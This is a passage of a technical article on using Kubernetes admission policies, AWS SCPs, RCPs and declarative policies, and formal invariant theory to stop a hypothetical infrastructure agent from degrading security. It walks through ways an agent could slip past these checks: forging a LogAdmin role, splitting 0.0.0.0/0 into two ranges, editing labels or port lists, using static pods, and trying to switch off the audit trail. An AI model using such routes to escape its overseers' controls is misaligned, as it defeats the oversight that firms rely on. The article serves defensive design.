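The request creates a pod outside `kube-system`, so the policy applies. The combined list contains `search` and `raise-limit`. `search` has no security section and doesn't meet the conditions, but `raise-limit` meets all three, so `exists` is true. The policy reverses that result to false, and the API server returns an error that names the policy and includes its message. The server doesn't store the pod, so the init container never runs.

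The agent reports the error, and an engineer raises the limit on the machines through the firm's usual process for maintaining them. The agent then submits the pod without the init container:

```yaml
spec:
  containers:
  - name: search
    image: registry.example.com/search:4.2
```

The combined list now has one entry, which doesn't meet the conditions, so the expression is true and the API server stores the pod. The agent could also have kept the init container and set `privileged: false`. The policy would have accepted that pod too, but the command would have failed and the database would still not have started. The policy checks for forbidden settings and can't test whether the pod will work.

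The policy is also much narrower than the baseline level. A pod that mounts the machine's whole disk can be almost as dangerous as a privileged one, but it passes this policy and fails baseline. Baseline is the better choice for a firm that only wants to stop pods from taking over machines, and the firm can keep CEL for rules that the built-in levels don't include.

### Engines outside the API server

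The third method is an admission webhook. The API server sends a description of the request to another program and waits for its decision. Mutating webhooks run in the first phase, and validating webhooks run at the end of the second, after the CEL policies.

Gatekeeper is a webhook built on OPA that takes rules written in Rego. Since version 3, it has stored its policies as Kubernetes objects, which according to Kubernetes (2019) makes them easier to share. A template contains the Rego code, and a "constraint" applies the template to particular objects with particular values. Kyverno, the other widely used engine, can take rules in CEL as well as in its own format. Giant Swarm runs Kubernetes clusters for customers and, according to its *Security policy enforcement*, enforces the Pod Security Standards with Kyverno instead of the built-in controller. It can do this because the standards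 only list settings, which any engine can check.

A webhook can use more information than a CEL policy because it is an ordinary program. It can contact a signing service or look up other objects in the cluster. Some rules depend on such lookups, including Open Policy Agent's *Unique Ingress Host*. An ingress is an object that directs web traffic for an address, such as shop.example.com, to a program in the cluster. If two ingresses use the same address, one team's traffic may go to another team. To prevent this, the rule compares each address in a new ingress with those in all existing ingresses and reports a violation if it finds a match.

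### Why Gatekeeper's data can be out of date

The rule reads existing ingresses from `data.inventory`, Gatekeeper's own copy of selected objects, rather than from etcd. An administrator lists the kinds of object to copy. Open Policy Agent's *Replicating Data* states only that the objects will be "eventually synced". Gatekeeper receives a change after the API server has stored it, so its copy is briefly out of date.

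Two agents might create an ingress for shop.example.com at almost the same time. The API server accepts the first. If the second request reaches Gatekeeper before the first ingress appears in its copy, Gatekeeper finds no conflict and the API server accepts the second as well. The delay can also cause a wrongful refusal if somebody has just deleted an ingress that is still in the copy. Vicarius' *CVE-2021-43979* (2021) reproduces a 2021 public vulnerability record that describes this kind of inconsistency as a possible way around a policy. Gatekeeper's maintainers dispute that it is a vulnerability because Kubernetes itself is only eventually consistent.

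If Gatekeeper doesn't copy a kind of object that a rule needs, the problem lasts longer than a short delay. Virginia Tech's *OPA Gatekeeper* says that the software copies only certain objects on the university's platform, and that users must edit the configuration if a rule needs others. Until someone does, the rule searches an empty list, finds no conflict and accepts every request. The firm's Rego rule for remote administration ports also finds nothing to reject when the plan is not where the rule expects it.

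These weaknesses affect only rules that depend on other objects. A rule about privileged containers depends only on the pod in the request, so an outdated copy of another object can't affect it. Where possible, a firm should write invariants that can be checked from the request alone. For example, it could give each namespace its own set of web addresses and check every ingress against that set, instead of searching other ingresses for duplicates.

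### Two organisations' choices

In August 2026, the team that runs the infrastructure of GOV.UK, the British government's website, considered moving to the built-in policies. Its decision record, *Use of admission policy* (2026), acknowledges that these are faster and more reliable than webhooks, which the team also has to run itself. But the team decided to keep Gatekeeper and use it wherever possible, because its engineers already know Rego and would otherwise have a second language to remember. They also expect to use OPA in their upcoming work with Concourse, a tool for running pipelines. The team allows built-in policies where Gatekeeper falls short, such as for a mutation that depends on who sent the request.

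The payments company Square needed to replace Pod Security Policies, an older Kubernetes feature. Square's *Kube-Policies* lists the requirements, which included trial runs of new rules, automatic correction of faulty settings, thorough testing and a way to manage exceptions. Square considered Gatekeeper, Kyverno and other tools, but found that none met all its requirements at the time or could develop quickly enough. It built its own engine on top of OPA instead. Kubernetes removed Pod Security Policies in 2022, so Square's assessment of the other tools may be out of date.

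Square introduces each rule in three stages: the rule first only adds a note to the audit log, then warns users, and finally denies requests. Each stage is applied in the development environment before production. Square warns that a faulty rule could make the whole cluster unusable if it blocked an update to the software that connects the cluster's network. The built-in CEL policies now have the same three actions, so a firm no longer needs its own engine to introduce rules in stages.

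Automatic correction is less suitable than refusal for changes by agents. It saves people work but causes drift, because the agent's file still contains the faulty setting. Kubernetes' overview also warns that automated controllers may break when the object they read back differs from the one they submitted. After a refusal, the agent can use the error message to correct its file.

Neither organisation reports whether its choice prevented more misconfigurations. GOV.UK based its choice on staff skills and tool reuse, which is sensible when the engines can enforce most of the same rules.

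### Stored objects and running containers

Admission controllers act only when a request arrives. If the firm adds the policy against privileged containers today, a privileged pod that started yesterday keeps running. The built-in levels have the same limit. When an administrator adds or changes an "enforce" label, the API server checks the pods already in the namespace but only returns warnings about those that violate the new level, according to Kubernetes' *Enforce Pod Security Standards with Namespace Labels*. An administrator can get the same warnings from a trial run before making the change.

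The design document for CEL policies leaves checks of stored objects to other tools. Gatekeeper has an audit function that periodically tests existing objects against the same constraints it uses at admission. In an example from Ubuntu's *OPA gatekeeper*, every namespace must have a certain label. Gatekeeper refuses a new namespace without the label, and the audit later reports six violations among objects that existed before the rule. The audit is a detective control, so somebody still has to correct those six, but it finds objects that no admission check has examined. It can also catch the duplicate ingress once Gatekeeper's copy is up to date.

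Audits check a pod's configuration, not the activity inside it. A container that passed every check can still download malicious software or send customer records to an outsider without making a request to the API server. If an agent asks to open a command line in a running container, an admission controller can refuse the connection, but if it allows the connection, it doesn't receive the commands the agent then types. Detecting such activity requires software that monitors processes and network traffic on the machines running the containers.

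## How does a cloud provider limit every account in an organisation?

Admission control protects one Kubernetes cluster. The hypothetical firm's customer-data bucket and audit log are outside it, in AWS accounts whose administrators can change almost anything. AWS Organizations, the service for managing many accounts together, arranges them in a tree. The root is at the top, and organisational units (OUs) beneath it group accounts by purpose, such as production or testing. The management account runs the organisation, and all the others are member accounts. A service control policy (SCP) that the firm attaches to the root or an OU applies to every member account beneath it, including accounts that join later.

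### A cap that grants nothing

AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* explains that an SCP limits permissions but doesn't grant any. An agent still needs ordinary permissions from the account's administrator, and an action succeeds only if every applicable layer of policy allows it.

This rule can be written with sets. Let P be the actions that the account's own policies allow the agent, and let each S be the actions that the SCPs at one level of the tree allow. D contains every action that any applicable policy explicitly denies. The agent can then perform the actions in E:

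```text
E = (P ∩ S_root ∩ S_OU ∩ S_account) − D
```

The symbol ∩ keeps only the actions that appear in both sets, and the minus sign removes the denied ones. When the agent and the resource belong to the same account, AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* describes P itself as a union, so a permission on either the agent's role or the resource is usually enough.

If the agent has no permissions, P is empty, so E is empty too, whatever the SCPs allow. If the agent is a full administrator, P contains every action, so E is the set of actions the SCPs allow. Adding permissions to P can never extend E beyond that set.

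An action needs an "allow" at every level from the root down to the account, but a "deny" at any one level blocks it (AWS's *SCP evaluation*). AWS starts each level with a default policy, FullAWSAccess, that allows everything. A firm can keep this default and add denials, or replace it with a list of permitted services. Adding such a list without removing the default restricts nothing, because an action needs an allow from only one policy at each level. Removing the default without a replacement blocks every action from the member accounts.

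In September 2025, AWS (2025) made SCPs easier to write precisely by letting them use the full language of its ordinary permission policies, so an "allow" can now name particular resources and conditions. In May 2026, AWS (2026) raised the number of SCPs a firm can attach at each point in the tree from 5 to 10, and the maximum size of each from 5,120 to 10,240 characters. The larger size leaves more room for rules that list forbidden actions, which grow with each action added.

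### An administrator tries to stop the audit log

The firm's audit log comes from CloudTrail, the AWS service that records calls to AWS's API. A "trail" is the setting that delivers those records to a bucket. Suppose that an employee asks the agent to reduce storage costs. The agent finds that the trail produces a large volume of files, and it tries to switch the trail off. Its role allows every action on every resource, but the firm has attached this SCP to the root:

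```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Sid": "ProtectAuditLog",
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Action": [
      "cloudtrail:StopLogging",
      "cloudtrail:DeleteTrail",
      "cloudtrail:UpdateTrail",
      "cloudtrail:PutEventSelectors"
    ],
    "Resource": "arn:aws:cloudtrail:*:*:trail/firm-audit",
    "Condition": {
      "ArnNotLike": {
        "aws:PrincipalArn": "arn:aws:iam::*:role/LogAdmin"
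      }
    }
  }]
}
```

AWS Control Tower, a service that sets up organisations with ready-made controls, blocks the same four actions on its own trails (AWS's *Mandatory controls*). `StopLogging` pauses the trail and `DeleteTrail` removes it. `UpdateTrail can send the records somewhere else, and `PutEventSelectors` can reduce which events the trail records. A rule that blocked only `StopLogging` would leave three other ways to lose records.

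When the agent calls `StopLogging`, AWS first identifies the caller and gathers the details of the request. It then searches all applicable policies for an explicit deny, and a single match ends the evaluation, according to AWS (2025). Here the action is on the list, the trail has the protected name, and the agent's role isn't LogAdmin, so AWS refuses the request and the trail keeps running. In the formula, `StopLogging` is in P but also in D. The agent could give its role further permissions, but these would enlarge P and leave D unchanged.

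The asterisk in the address of the LogAdmin exception stands for any account, so an agent with administrator rights could create a role called LogAdmin in its own account and use it to stop the trail. The firm should add a second statement that denies creating or changing a role with that name. Control Tower does this for its own roles, denying actions that include creating a role, changing its permissions and changing who may use it.

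A running trail is also of little use if somebody deletes the records it has delivered. One of Control Tower's newer SCPs protects the log buckets by denying all S3 actions except those on a list. The list includes `DeleteObject` and `DeleteObjectVersion`, so the SCP protects the buckets' settings but does not prevent someone from deleting the files inside. The firm could deny those two actions as well, or set a retention lock on the files.

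Ready-made rules can change when the product that supplies them is updated. When a customer upgrades to version 4.0 of Control Tower's standard set-up, AWS deletes certain controls that protected trails created by older versions. A firm that still relies on such a trail should write its own SCP to protect it before upgrading.

### Callers that an SCP does not limit

SCPs do not affect users and roles in the management account. If the firm's agent had an administrator role there, it could stop a trail in that account despite the SCP at the organisation's root. The firm should therefore give the agent roles only in member accounts, where SCPs apply even to an account's root user. SCPs also apply to delegated administrators, which are member accounts that handle some organisation-wide tasks.

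SCPs don't limit service-linked roles either, which AWS services use to act on a customer's behalf. *Using Service Control Policies to protect security baselines*, by the security company Wiz, describes an SCP that stops people from creating or changing the role that Wiz's scanner uses. The SCP can't stop a service-linked role from setting up the role that CloudFormation StackSets, an AWS feature that deploys the same template to many accounts, relies on. An agent allowed to use such a feature may therefore be able to cause a change that it couldn't make directly.

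An SCP also does not restrict callers from accounts outside the organisation, even when they use the firm's own resources. AWS lists a few other exceptions, such as a root user signing up for a support plan, but these matter much less for an infrastructure agent.

### Why a shared bucket needs another kind of policy

If the firm's business partner has its own AWS account, the agent could add that account to the bucket policy, a document attached to the bucket that lists who may use it, instead of making the bucket public. But if the agent enters the wrong account number, or takes one from a planted instruction, it gives a stranger access to the customer records.

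AWS's documentation uses the same arrangement to show the limit of an SCP. Account A owns a bucket whose policy grants access to users from account B, which is outside the organisation. An SCP on account A doesn't apply to those users. It could stop the agent from editing the bucket policy, but any access already granted would continue to work.

In November 2024, AWS (2024) introduced resource control policies (RCPs) for this purpose. An RCP sets the most that anyone can do with the resources in a member account. AWS's *Resource control policies (RCPs)* goes back to accounts A and B: an RCP on account A does apply when B's users open A's bucket. The firm could attach the following one:

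```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Sid": "OnlyUsAndThePartner",
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Principal": "*",
    "Action": "s3:*",
    "Resource": "*",
    "Condition": {
      "StringNotEqualsIfExists": {
        "aws:PrincipalOrgID": "o-examplefirm",
        "aws:PrincipalAccount": "111122223333"
      },
      "BoolIfExists": { "aws:PrincipalIsAWSService": "false" }
    }
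  }]
}
```

AWS refuses a request only if all the conditions are true: the caller isn't in the firm's organisation, isn't in the partner's account (111122223333) and isn't an AWS service. "IfExists" makes a condition count as true when the request lacks the value it checks. An anonymous download has no organisation or account, so the RCP blocks it too. The partner still needs a grant in the bucket policy, because an RCP doesn't grant permissions. In the formula, an RCP is one more set in the intersection.

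Some requirements, such as refusing unencrypted uploads to a bucket, could be written as either an SCP or an RCP. AWS points out that an RCP may be preferable if a firm's outside suppliers upload files, because an SCP would check only the firm's own users.

An RCP has gaps too, because it doesn't apply to resources outside the organisation, such as a bucket in a stranger's account. If the agent tries to copy customer records to that bucket, an SCP can block the copy because the agent is one of the firm's own identities. AWS therefore suggests using the two together to create a "data perimeter", in which the firm's identities can use only trusted resources and only trusted identities can use the firm's resources.

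RCPs share two of the SCP's limits: they don't cover resources in the management account or calls by service-linked roles. They also work only for some services. AWS launched them with support for five, including S3, and the security vendor Native counted 44 entries on AWS's list in August 2026 (*AWS RCP Support by Service*).

### Filtering actions and fixing settings

SCPs and RCPs both evaluate requests, so whoever writes them has to anticipate which requests could cause harm. For example, a firm may want to keep off the serial console in EC2, AWS's virtual machine service, which gives an engineer a command line on a machine even when the machine's network is down. It can do this with an SCP that denies the action for enabling the console. If AWS later adds another action with the same effect, the SCP won't block it until somebody adds the new name. Native's *AWS Declarative Policies Explained*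 identifies this as a common mistake in using SCPs to enforce settings.

A firm can reduce this risk by listing the actions it permits and denying the rest, as Control Tower does for its log buckets. Such a rule blocks every new action until someone reviews it, which can interrupt work when AWS changes a service.

Declarative policies enforce the setting itself. They became generally available in December 2024 (AWS's *Amazon Web Services announces declarative policies* (2024)). When the firm declares that the serial console is off, EC2 refuses any operation that would turn it on. According to AWS's *Declarative policies*, the service's control plane, which manages its configuration, enforces this regardless of the caller's permissions, so the policy also covers service-linked roles. AWS promises that the setting will hold when it adds new actions or features. The firm no longer has to update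 its list of actions, but it has to trust AWS to apply the setting to every new action.

The two approaches look very different in a rule about the Instance Metadata Service (IMDS), which programs on a virtual machine use to obtain temporary AWS credentials. Version 1 responds to a simple web request, so an attacker can steal the credentials by tricking a web application into fetching an address the attacker chooses. Version 2 requires a token first, which blocks most of these attacks.

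The SCP in AWS's *Example SCPs for Amazon Elastic Compute Cloud (Amazon EC2)* uses four statements to require version 2 of the instance metadata service. They block the launch of machines without version 2, limit how far the token may travel across a network, reject API calls made with credentials from version 1, and block later changes to the metadata settings. A declarative policy can require version 2 with two fields, and EC2 then refuses to launch a machine with version 1 or to turn version 1 on later. However, machines that already use version 1 can keep using it under the declarative policy, whereas the SCP rejects API calls made with the credentials they obtain through version 1.

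A firm can also customise the error message that a declarative policy returns. The message could give an agent the permitted setting or the name of the team that approves exceptions. AWS doesn't let firms customise the "access denied" message from an SCP.

AWS advises customers to use a declarative policy wherever one exists for the control they want. This is sensible for a fixed setting, but a rule such as "only the network team may create VPCs" depends on who makes the request, so it still needs an SCP.

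### The settings that AWS can hold

AWS now uses "declarative policies" as the name of a whole category, which has eleven types in AWS's *Declarative policies in Amazon Organizations*. Some manage backups or labels. The original type is now called an EC2 policy, and AWS's *EC2 policy syntax and examples* lists seven settings for it:

| Setting | What the firm can enforce | What can remain open |
|---|---|---|
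| VPC Block Public Access | No incoming internet traffic through internet gateways, or none in either direction | Networks that an account excludes, if the policy permits exclusions |
| Serial console access | Console on or off | No exceptions listed |
| Image Block Public Access | No new public sharing of machine images | Images that were already public |
| Allowed images | Only images that meet the firm's criteria | All images, if the policy is in audit mode |
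| Instance metadata | Version 2 for new machines | Existing machines that use version 1 |
| Snapshot Block Public Access | No new public sharing of disk copies, or no public sharing at all | Copies that were already public, under the weaker option |
| VPC encryption controls | Encrypted traffic within private networks | Networks with incompatible resources, which stay in monitoring mode |

The last column shows that the name of a setting is not enough to establish an invariant. "Snapshot Block Public Access" can be active while a copy of the customer database shared last year is still public. The firm needs the stronger option, `block_all_sharing`, which makes existing public copies private. Before it attaches a policy, it can also generate an account status report to find accounts whose current settings differ.

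Buckets have a separate type of policy, which since November 2025 has let a firm enforce S3's Block Public Access settings across its organisation (AWS's *Amazon S3 Block Public Access now supports organization-level enforcement* (2025)). The policy overrides each account's own choice and turns all four settings on or off together, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 policies*. This is the closest match to the invariant "no customer-data bucket is public". However, the policy covers every bucket in an account, so the firm has to move its public marketing images to an account the policy doesn't cover. It also has to check policies lower in the tree, because Native warns that a more permissive S3 policy on an OU or account can override a stricter one above it.

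Detaching a declarative policy returns the setting to its earlier state. If an account allowed public buckets before the firm attached its S3 policy, it allows them again as soon as the policy is detached. A bucket with a forgotten public grant could then become readable without any other change. Detaching an SCP, by contrast, would leave the audit trail running until somebody stopped it. The firm can make detachment safer by choosing the secure setting in each account before it attaches the declarative policy. For encryption controls, AWS warns that individual networks may not return to their earlier state.

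### Two sets of rules written by AWS

AWS's *Managed policies for your organization* gives the full text of the SCPs that AWS applies to "projects", a simplified way of using its cloud that it has so far released to a limited number of customers. The first rule, "BlockOrgEscape", stops anyone in a project from closing the account, leaving the organisation or accepting an invitation to another one. Without it, an administrator could escape every SCP by taking the account out of the organisation. A second rule protects the roles that AWS uses to manage the project. Customers can't change either rule, and both stay in place when a customer switches on advanced features.

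Other rules limit the project to a few Regions, the geographical areas where AWS runs data centres. This would prevent an agent from starting servers in a Region the firm doesn't monitor. None of the printed SCPs specifically covers turning off an audit trail, so a firm can't assume the set prevents it.

AWS applies further SCPs when a project approaches its spending limit. These control costs by denying the creation of new servers and databases, but they also block new network firewalls, web firewalls, encryption keys and stored secrets. An agent that found an exposed application at that moment couldn't create a new firewall to protect it.

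The first statement in the RCP for projects, "DenyAnyoneOutsideMyOrgAndAWS", applies only when a request includes the caller's identity. Despite its name, it doesn't block anonymous downloads from a public bucket, because those requests include no identity. The hypothetical firm's RCP does block them, because its conditions are true when values are missing. A project would need Block Public Access to stop anonymous downloads.

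A larger set of rules supports FedRAMP, the US government programme that authorises cloud services for federal agencies. The programme's newer process, FedRAMP 20x, uses 46 "key security indicators". AWS's *Preventive controls for FedRAMP 20x* describes a repository of 74 SCPs, each labelled with the indicators it supports. AWS argues that an SCP can make a forbidden configuration "structurally impossible", so that an independent assessor can check one policy instead of sampling hundreds of resources.

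Three of the printed examples fall short of that claim:

- **Encrypted disks.** The SCP refuses to create an unencrypted disk with `CreateVolume`. Launching a virtual machine also creates disks, through `RunInstances`, which the rule doesn't mention.
- **Metadata version 2.** The SCP refuses to launch a machine without version 2. It doesn't stop anyone from turning version 1 on afterwards, which the longer SCP in AWS's EC2 examples does.
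- **Public buckets.** AWS describes this SCP as enforcing Block Public Access for the account, but the action it names changes the settings of a single bucket. It also puts all four settings under one "not equal" test. AWS requires every condition in such a test to be true, so on paper the rule refuses a request only if it turns off all four settings. A request that turned off three would pass.

The repository may contain other SCPs that close these gaps. But all three examples could pass AWS's assessment procedure, which checks that each SCP is in place, that it has no exceptions and that the denied actions fail. An assessor should also test other routes to the same result, such as launching a machine with an unencrypted disk. For public buckets and metadata, the firm could avoid most of this work by using declarative policies.

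AWS acknowledges that SCPs can't enforce some indicators, such as whether a firm keeps its logs long enough. It also recommends scanning infrastructure code and running detective controls.

### Azure Policy and Google Cloud's Organization Policy

Microsoft's Azure Policy applies rules to management groups, which are similar to OUs, or to the subscriptions and resource groups beneath them. Each rule has a condition about a resource's properties and an effect that applies when the condition is true. The "deny" effect refuses a request to create or update the resource. A firm could use it to refuse any storage account (Azure's container for stored data) that permits anonymous access. The rule is closer to a declarative policy than to an SCP because it tests the property rather than the name of an action, but firms can write their own conditions. The rule doesn't change storage accounts that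 already permit anonymous access, but Azure reports them as non-compliant. Another effect, "deployIfNotExists", can add a missing setting after someone creates a resource. For example, it can set up the delivery of the resource's logs to a central store, whereas an SCP can only stop an agent from turning logging off.

Google Cloud's Organization Policy sets constraints on an organisation, a folder or a project, and the levels below inherit them. As in Azure, the constraints mainly concern configuration, while a separate system decides who may act. Google supplies many ready-made constraints, and firms can write their own in CEL, the language that Kubernetes uses for its built-in admission policies. Most constraints affect only new changes, so a resource that already violates one can remain, but the constraint that prevents public access to Cloud Storage also covers existing buckets. Google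 also has separate deny policies, which block chosen permissions for chosen users and serve much the same purpose as an SCP. A firm that uses all three clouds therefore has to start from the invariant, rather than translate its AWS rules one by one, and check for each provider whether a control covers existing resources and which callers it leaves out.

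## Which security degradations can an invariant rule out?

An invariant must hold at all times, but service control policies and admission policies check one request at a time. Under certain conditions, a firm can use mathematical induction to rule out a degradation (a change, or a failure to act, that leaves a system less secure than before) by checking each change separately.

### From one change to every later state

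Let s be a configuration, meaning all the settings in the firm's accounts at one moment, and let I(s) mean that s satisfies the invariant. The argument then has two premises and a conclusion:

```text
Start:       I holds in the first configuration.
Step:        If I(s) holds and the check admits a change from s to t,
             then I(t) holds.
Conclusion:  I holds in every configuration that admitted changes can reach.
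```

One invariant for the hypothetical firm might be that the customer-data bucket is not public. An engineer confirms on Monday that the bucket is private. The check refuses any change that would make it public, so every later change starts with a private bucket and leaves it private, however many changes follow. An agent could send 10,000 harmful requests overnight without making the bucket public, whereas a filter that caught 99.9% of them would let about ten through.

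The step can fail even when the invariant looks safe. Suppose the firm's SCP exempts any role called LogAdmin, and an agent creates its own role with that name. The audit trail is still running, but the SCP will now allow the agent's request to stop it. The firm has to strengthen the invariant to "the trail is running, and only the logging team can use a role called LogAdmin". The agent's request to create the role then violates the invariant, so a check can refuse it.

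### What the argument takes for granted

The initial configuration has to satisfy the invariant. A new rule against unencrypted databases leaves existing ones in place, so a firm should turn on the rule, then scan for existing violations and repair them. If it scans first and turns on the rule a week later, somebody can create another unencrypted database in between.

An invariant can rule out a degradation only if every change passes through the check. Kubernetes nodes can start "static" pods from files on their own disks without the API server's approval, so an agent that can write to those disks could run a privileged container that no admission controller has examined.

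The rule has to match the property the firm intends to enforce. The firm's Rego rule for remote administration ports checks for the address range 0.0.0.0/0. An agent could instead write two firewall rules, one for 0.0.0.0/1 and one for 128.0.0.0/1. Each covers half of all IPv4 addresses and neither equals 0.0.0.0/0, so both pass the check, and together they open the port to every IPv4 address. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes the same difficulty with a rule against sending messages. Whoever writes that rule has to find every way to send one, including obscure ways deep inside the system.

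Sometimes an invariant has to be reworded because it can't be enforced as written. One of Farris's invariants allows only cloud engineers to log in as the root user, and only from the office or its private network. AWS offers no way to prevent the login itself, so his SCP denies everything the root user tries to do from any other address. He doesn't mind, because a root user who logs in but can do nothing is a good reason to investigate.

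The rule also depends on accurate information. If it identifies customer-data buckets by a label, an agent that can edit labels could remove a bucket's label and then make the bucket public.

The rule has to stay in force. Schneider requires the controlled system to be unable to write to the mechanism that controls it. In the firm's OPA set-up, that mechanism includes the list of administration ports. An agent that deleted port 22 from the list would disable the check on SSH without changing the rule.

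Some statements can become false without any change to the configuration. A firm's firewall might admit 203.0.113.7 because that is the address of the firm's own gateway. If the firm gives up the address and the provider assigns it to another customer, the same rule admits that customer's traffic. The statement "no server runs software with a known serious flaw" becomes false when a researcher publishes a new flaw in software the firm already runs. The firm can replace such a statement with one about changes, such as "nobody may deploy software with a serious flaw known on that day", and use scans to find software whose flaws became known after it was deployed.

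### What a rule can enforce by refusing

Schneider studied mechanisms that watch a system's steps and stop it when the next step would violate a policy. Firewalls belong to this class, and SCPs and validating admission controllers work in much the same way. He proved that such a mechanism can enforce a policy only if the policy meets three requirements:

- It judges each sequence of steps by itself, without comparing it with other sequences the system might have produced.
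- Once a sequence has violated the policy, no later step can put it right.
- Every violation becomes apparent after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call a policy of this kind a safety property and summarise it as "nothing bad happens". "The audit trail never stops" is an example, because the policy is violated as soon as the trail stops. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) states that invariance arguments, such as the induction above, can prove safety properties.

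Schneider's mechanisms end the whole run, whereas AWS returns an error and lets the agent try something else. Schneider shows that letting the agent continue in this way does not change which policies a mechanism can enforce.

"Every database eventually gets a backup" is not a safety property. However long a database has gone without a backup, it could still get one later, so no finite sequence of steps proves a violation. In Schneider's example, a customer pays for a service. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else before delivering, but it can't make the seller deliver. Similarly, a check could refuse all of an agent's other changes until the agent has applied an overdue patch, but the agent might stop working instead.

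A deadline makes the requirement a safety property, but not an enforceable one. If the agent has to apply every patch within seven days, a missing patch becomes a violation when the seven days end, and no policy engine can stop time from passing. Schneider points out that counting steps instead of seconds solves this problem. The firm could allow 20 other changes before the patch and refuse the 21st until the patch is applied. Basin (2012) refines Schneider's theory and separates actions that a mechanism can prevent from those, like the passing of time, that it can only observe.

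Mechanisms that can add steps can enforce some policies that refusal can't. Azure's "deployIfNotExists" effect, which adds missing settings itself, is a practical example.

If one mechanism enforces safety property A and another enforces B, together they enforce both, so the firm can divide its invariants between SCPs and admission policies. A stricter rule also enforces any weaker rule that it implies, but it may block harmless work. In the extreme case, a rule that blocks every change enforces every safety property that holds at the start, but it also blocks all useful changes.

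A rule may also depend on earlier actions. Schneider gives the example of a program that may not send messages once it has read a file. His monitor has two states, "no file read" and "file read", and forbids sending in the second. A firm might want a similar rule that stops its agent from creating a connection to an outside network after reading customer records. An SCP evaluates each request separately and has no record of the earlier read. The firm would have to route the agent's requests through a gateway that keeps such a record, or use separate roles for the two tasks and stop the agent from holding both.

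### Secrets and averages

Suppose the firm's download page returns "forbidden" if a customer's file exists and "not found" if it doesn't. An outsider who types in company names can find out which are customers. Neither response is a violation by itself, since a page that always returned "forbidden" would reveal nothing. The difference between the responses leaks the information, so a check that examines one response at a time can't find the leak.

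Clarkson and Schneider call such requirements hyperproperties. They describe an ordinary property as a set P of permitted executions, and a system satisfies it if all of the system's executions are in P. A hyperproperty H is a set of permitted systems, where each system is itself a set of executions:

```text
Property:       T ⊆ P    every execution in T is acceptable by itself
Hyperproperty:  T ∈ H    the executions in T are acceptable together
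```

One example of a hyperproperty is noninterference, which requires that the actions of users with access to secrets have no effect on what other users observe. A limit on an average can also be a hyperproperty, such as a requirement that a service's mean response time across all executions stay below one second. One very slow execution doesn't violate this requirement if such executions are rare, so no rule about single executions can express it.

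Hyperproperties such as secrecy can also break when a system loses some of its possible behaviours, whereas safety properties cannot. Clarkson and Schneider imagine a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, chosen unpredictably. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. If someone removes the first two options, the system always outputs the secret. An agent could do something similar by turning off decoy traffic to save money, if the decoys were hiding when the firm's real transfers took place.

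*Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys the formal languages and checking methods developed since then. A firm with ordinary policy engines can more simply enforce a stricter safety property that implies the secrecy it wants. For example, the download page could reply "not found" to everyone without access, whether or not the file exists. A program can check that setting, but an employee who lacks permission to open an existing file will get a confusing message.

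### Where a chain of permitted changes can lead

Another limit is that no algorithm can determine, for every access-control system, whether some sequence of permitted changes could eventually give a user a particular permission. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved this in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976). Before letting an agent create roles and grant permissions, the firm therefore may not be able to determine whether the agent could eventually gain access to the customer records.

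In their model, a table has a row for each user or process and a column for each object, and each cell lists the user's or process's rights to the object. Commands can test whether certain rights are present, then add or remove rights and create or delete users and objects. A right "leaks" when a command puts it in a cell that didn't already contain it. The question is whether a leak can ever happen from a given starting table.

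The proof builds a general-purpose computer out of permissions. Each user stands for one cell of the computer's memory, and the commands carry out its program. A particular right leaks exactly when the program reaches its final state. An algorithm that could always predict leaks would therefore also predict whether any program finishes, which Turing proved impossible in 1936.

Harrison and colleagues stress that people can still prove particular systems safe despite this result, and they give an algorithm for a restricted family in which each command performs only one operation. Real systems limit how many objects can exist, which makes the safety question answerable in principle, though answering it may be very slow. Tripunitara and Li later found two errors in the paper, one in the analysis of the restricted family and one in a conversion between two versions of the question. Neither is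 in the proof of the main result.

Harrison and colleagues note that it is simple to tell whether a single command leaks a right, given the current table. The induction needs only this check. The firm does not have to predict every role that its agent might create, because its resource control policy on the bucket blocks callers from unapproved accounts, whatever permissions they have collected.

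If no such cap exists, a firm can still search for dangerous chains in its current permissions. *Cloud Resource Protection via Automated Security Property Reasoning* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three roles. R1 can take on the permissions of R2, R2 can take on those of R3, and R3 can attach policies to R1. Each link may look reasonable on its own, but together they let R1 give itself any permission.

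Their tool, Security Invariants, which AWS uses in its own security reviews, represents such links as a graph and looks for forbidden patterns. It scans snapshots of deployed resources and doesn't block changes. It can analyse more than 600 million resources in 24 hours, but one job with about 457,000 resources took just over 12 hours. An agent could create a loop and use it long before such a scan finished. The tool suits services that haven't launched yet, because a person can fix what it finds before customers depend on the service.

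### Checking a policy against every request

The inductive step is the claim that the check never admits a harmful change. Testing can support this claim but can't prove it, because a tester tries only some of the possible requests. AWS says of Cedar, its policy language for applications, that tests such as "Can Alice view this document?" catch only the obvious problems.

One of Farris's examples has a fault that a proof would find. The invariant allows only the cloud engineering team to delete imported encryption keys, and only from the office. The policy printed beneath it refuses a request if the caller is not in cloud engineering and the address is not an office address. AWS requires both conditions to be true before it refuses, so a caller who meets only one of the two requirements gets through. Let E mean that the caller is a cloud engineer and O that the request comes from the office:

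```text
The invariant permits:    E and O
The policy lets through:  E or O
Question:                 Can (E or O) be true while (E and O) is false?
```

A policy meant to let only engineers in the office delete the keys fails if its single denial applies only to requesters who are neither engineers nor in the office. An agent with administrator rights on an office server could still delete the keys, as could an engineer working from a café. A tester who tried only an engineer in the office and a stranger elsewhere would miss the fault. Writing a separate denial for each requirement fixes it.

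Real policies contain names, wildcards, dates and address ranges, so a person can't check all the combinations by hand. AWS built the tool Zelkova to check them. In *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (2018), Backes, Bolignano and colleagues explain that Zelkova turns a policy into a formula about the caller, the action, the resource and any other details of the request. The formula is true for exactly the requests the policy grants. Zelkova then passes the formula to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true or proves that none exist.

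They illustrate this with a university bucket that holds an exam and its answers. The policy allows everyone to read the course files but denies the answers to students. In outline, the formula is:

```text
    the action is "read" and the file is in the course folder
and not (the caller is a student and the file is the answer sheet)
```

A test would confirm that a student can't read the answers, but the whole folder is public, including the answers. If the solver looks for any caller from outside the university who makes the formula true, it finds one, because a stranger isn't a student.

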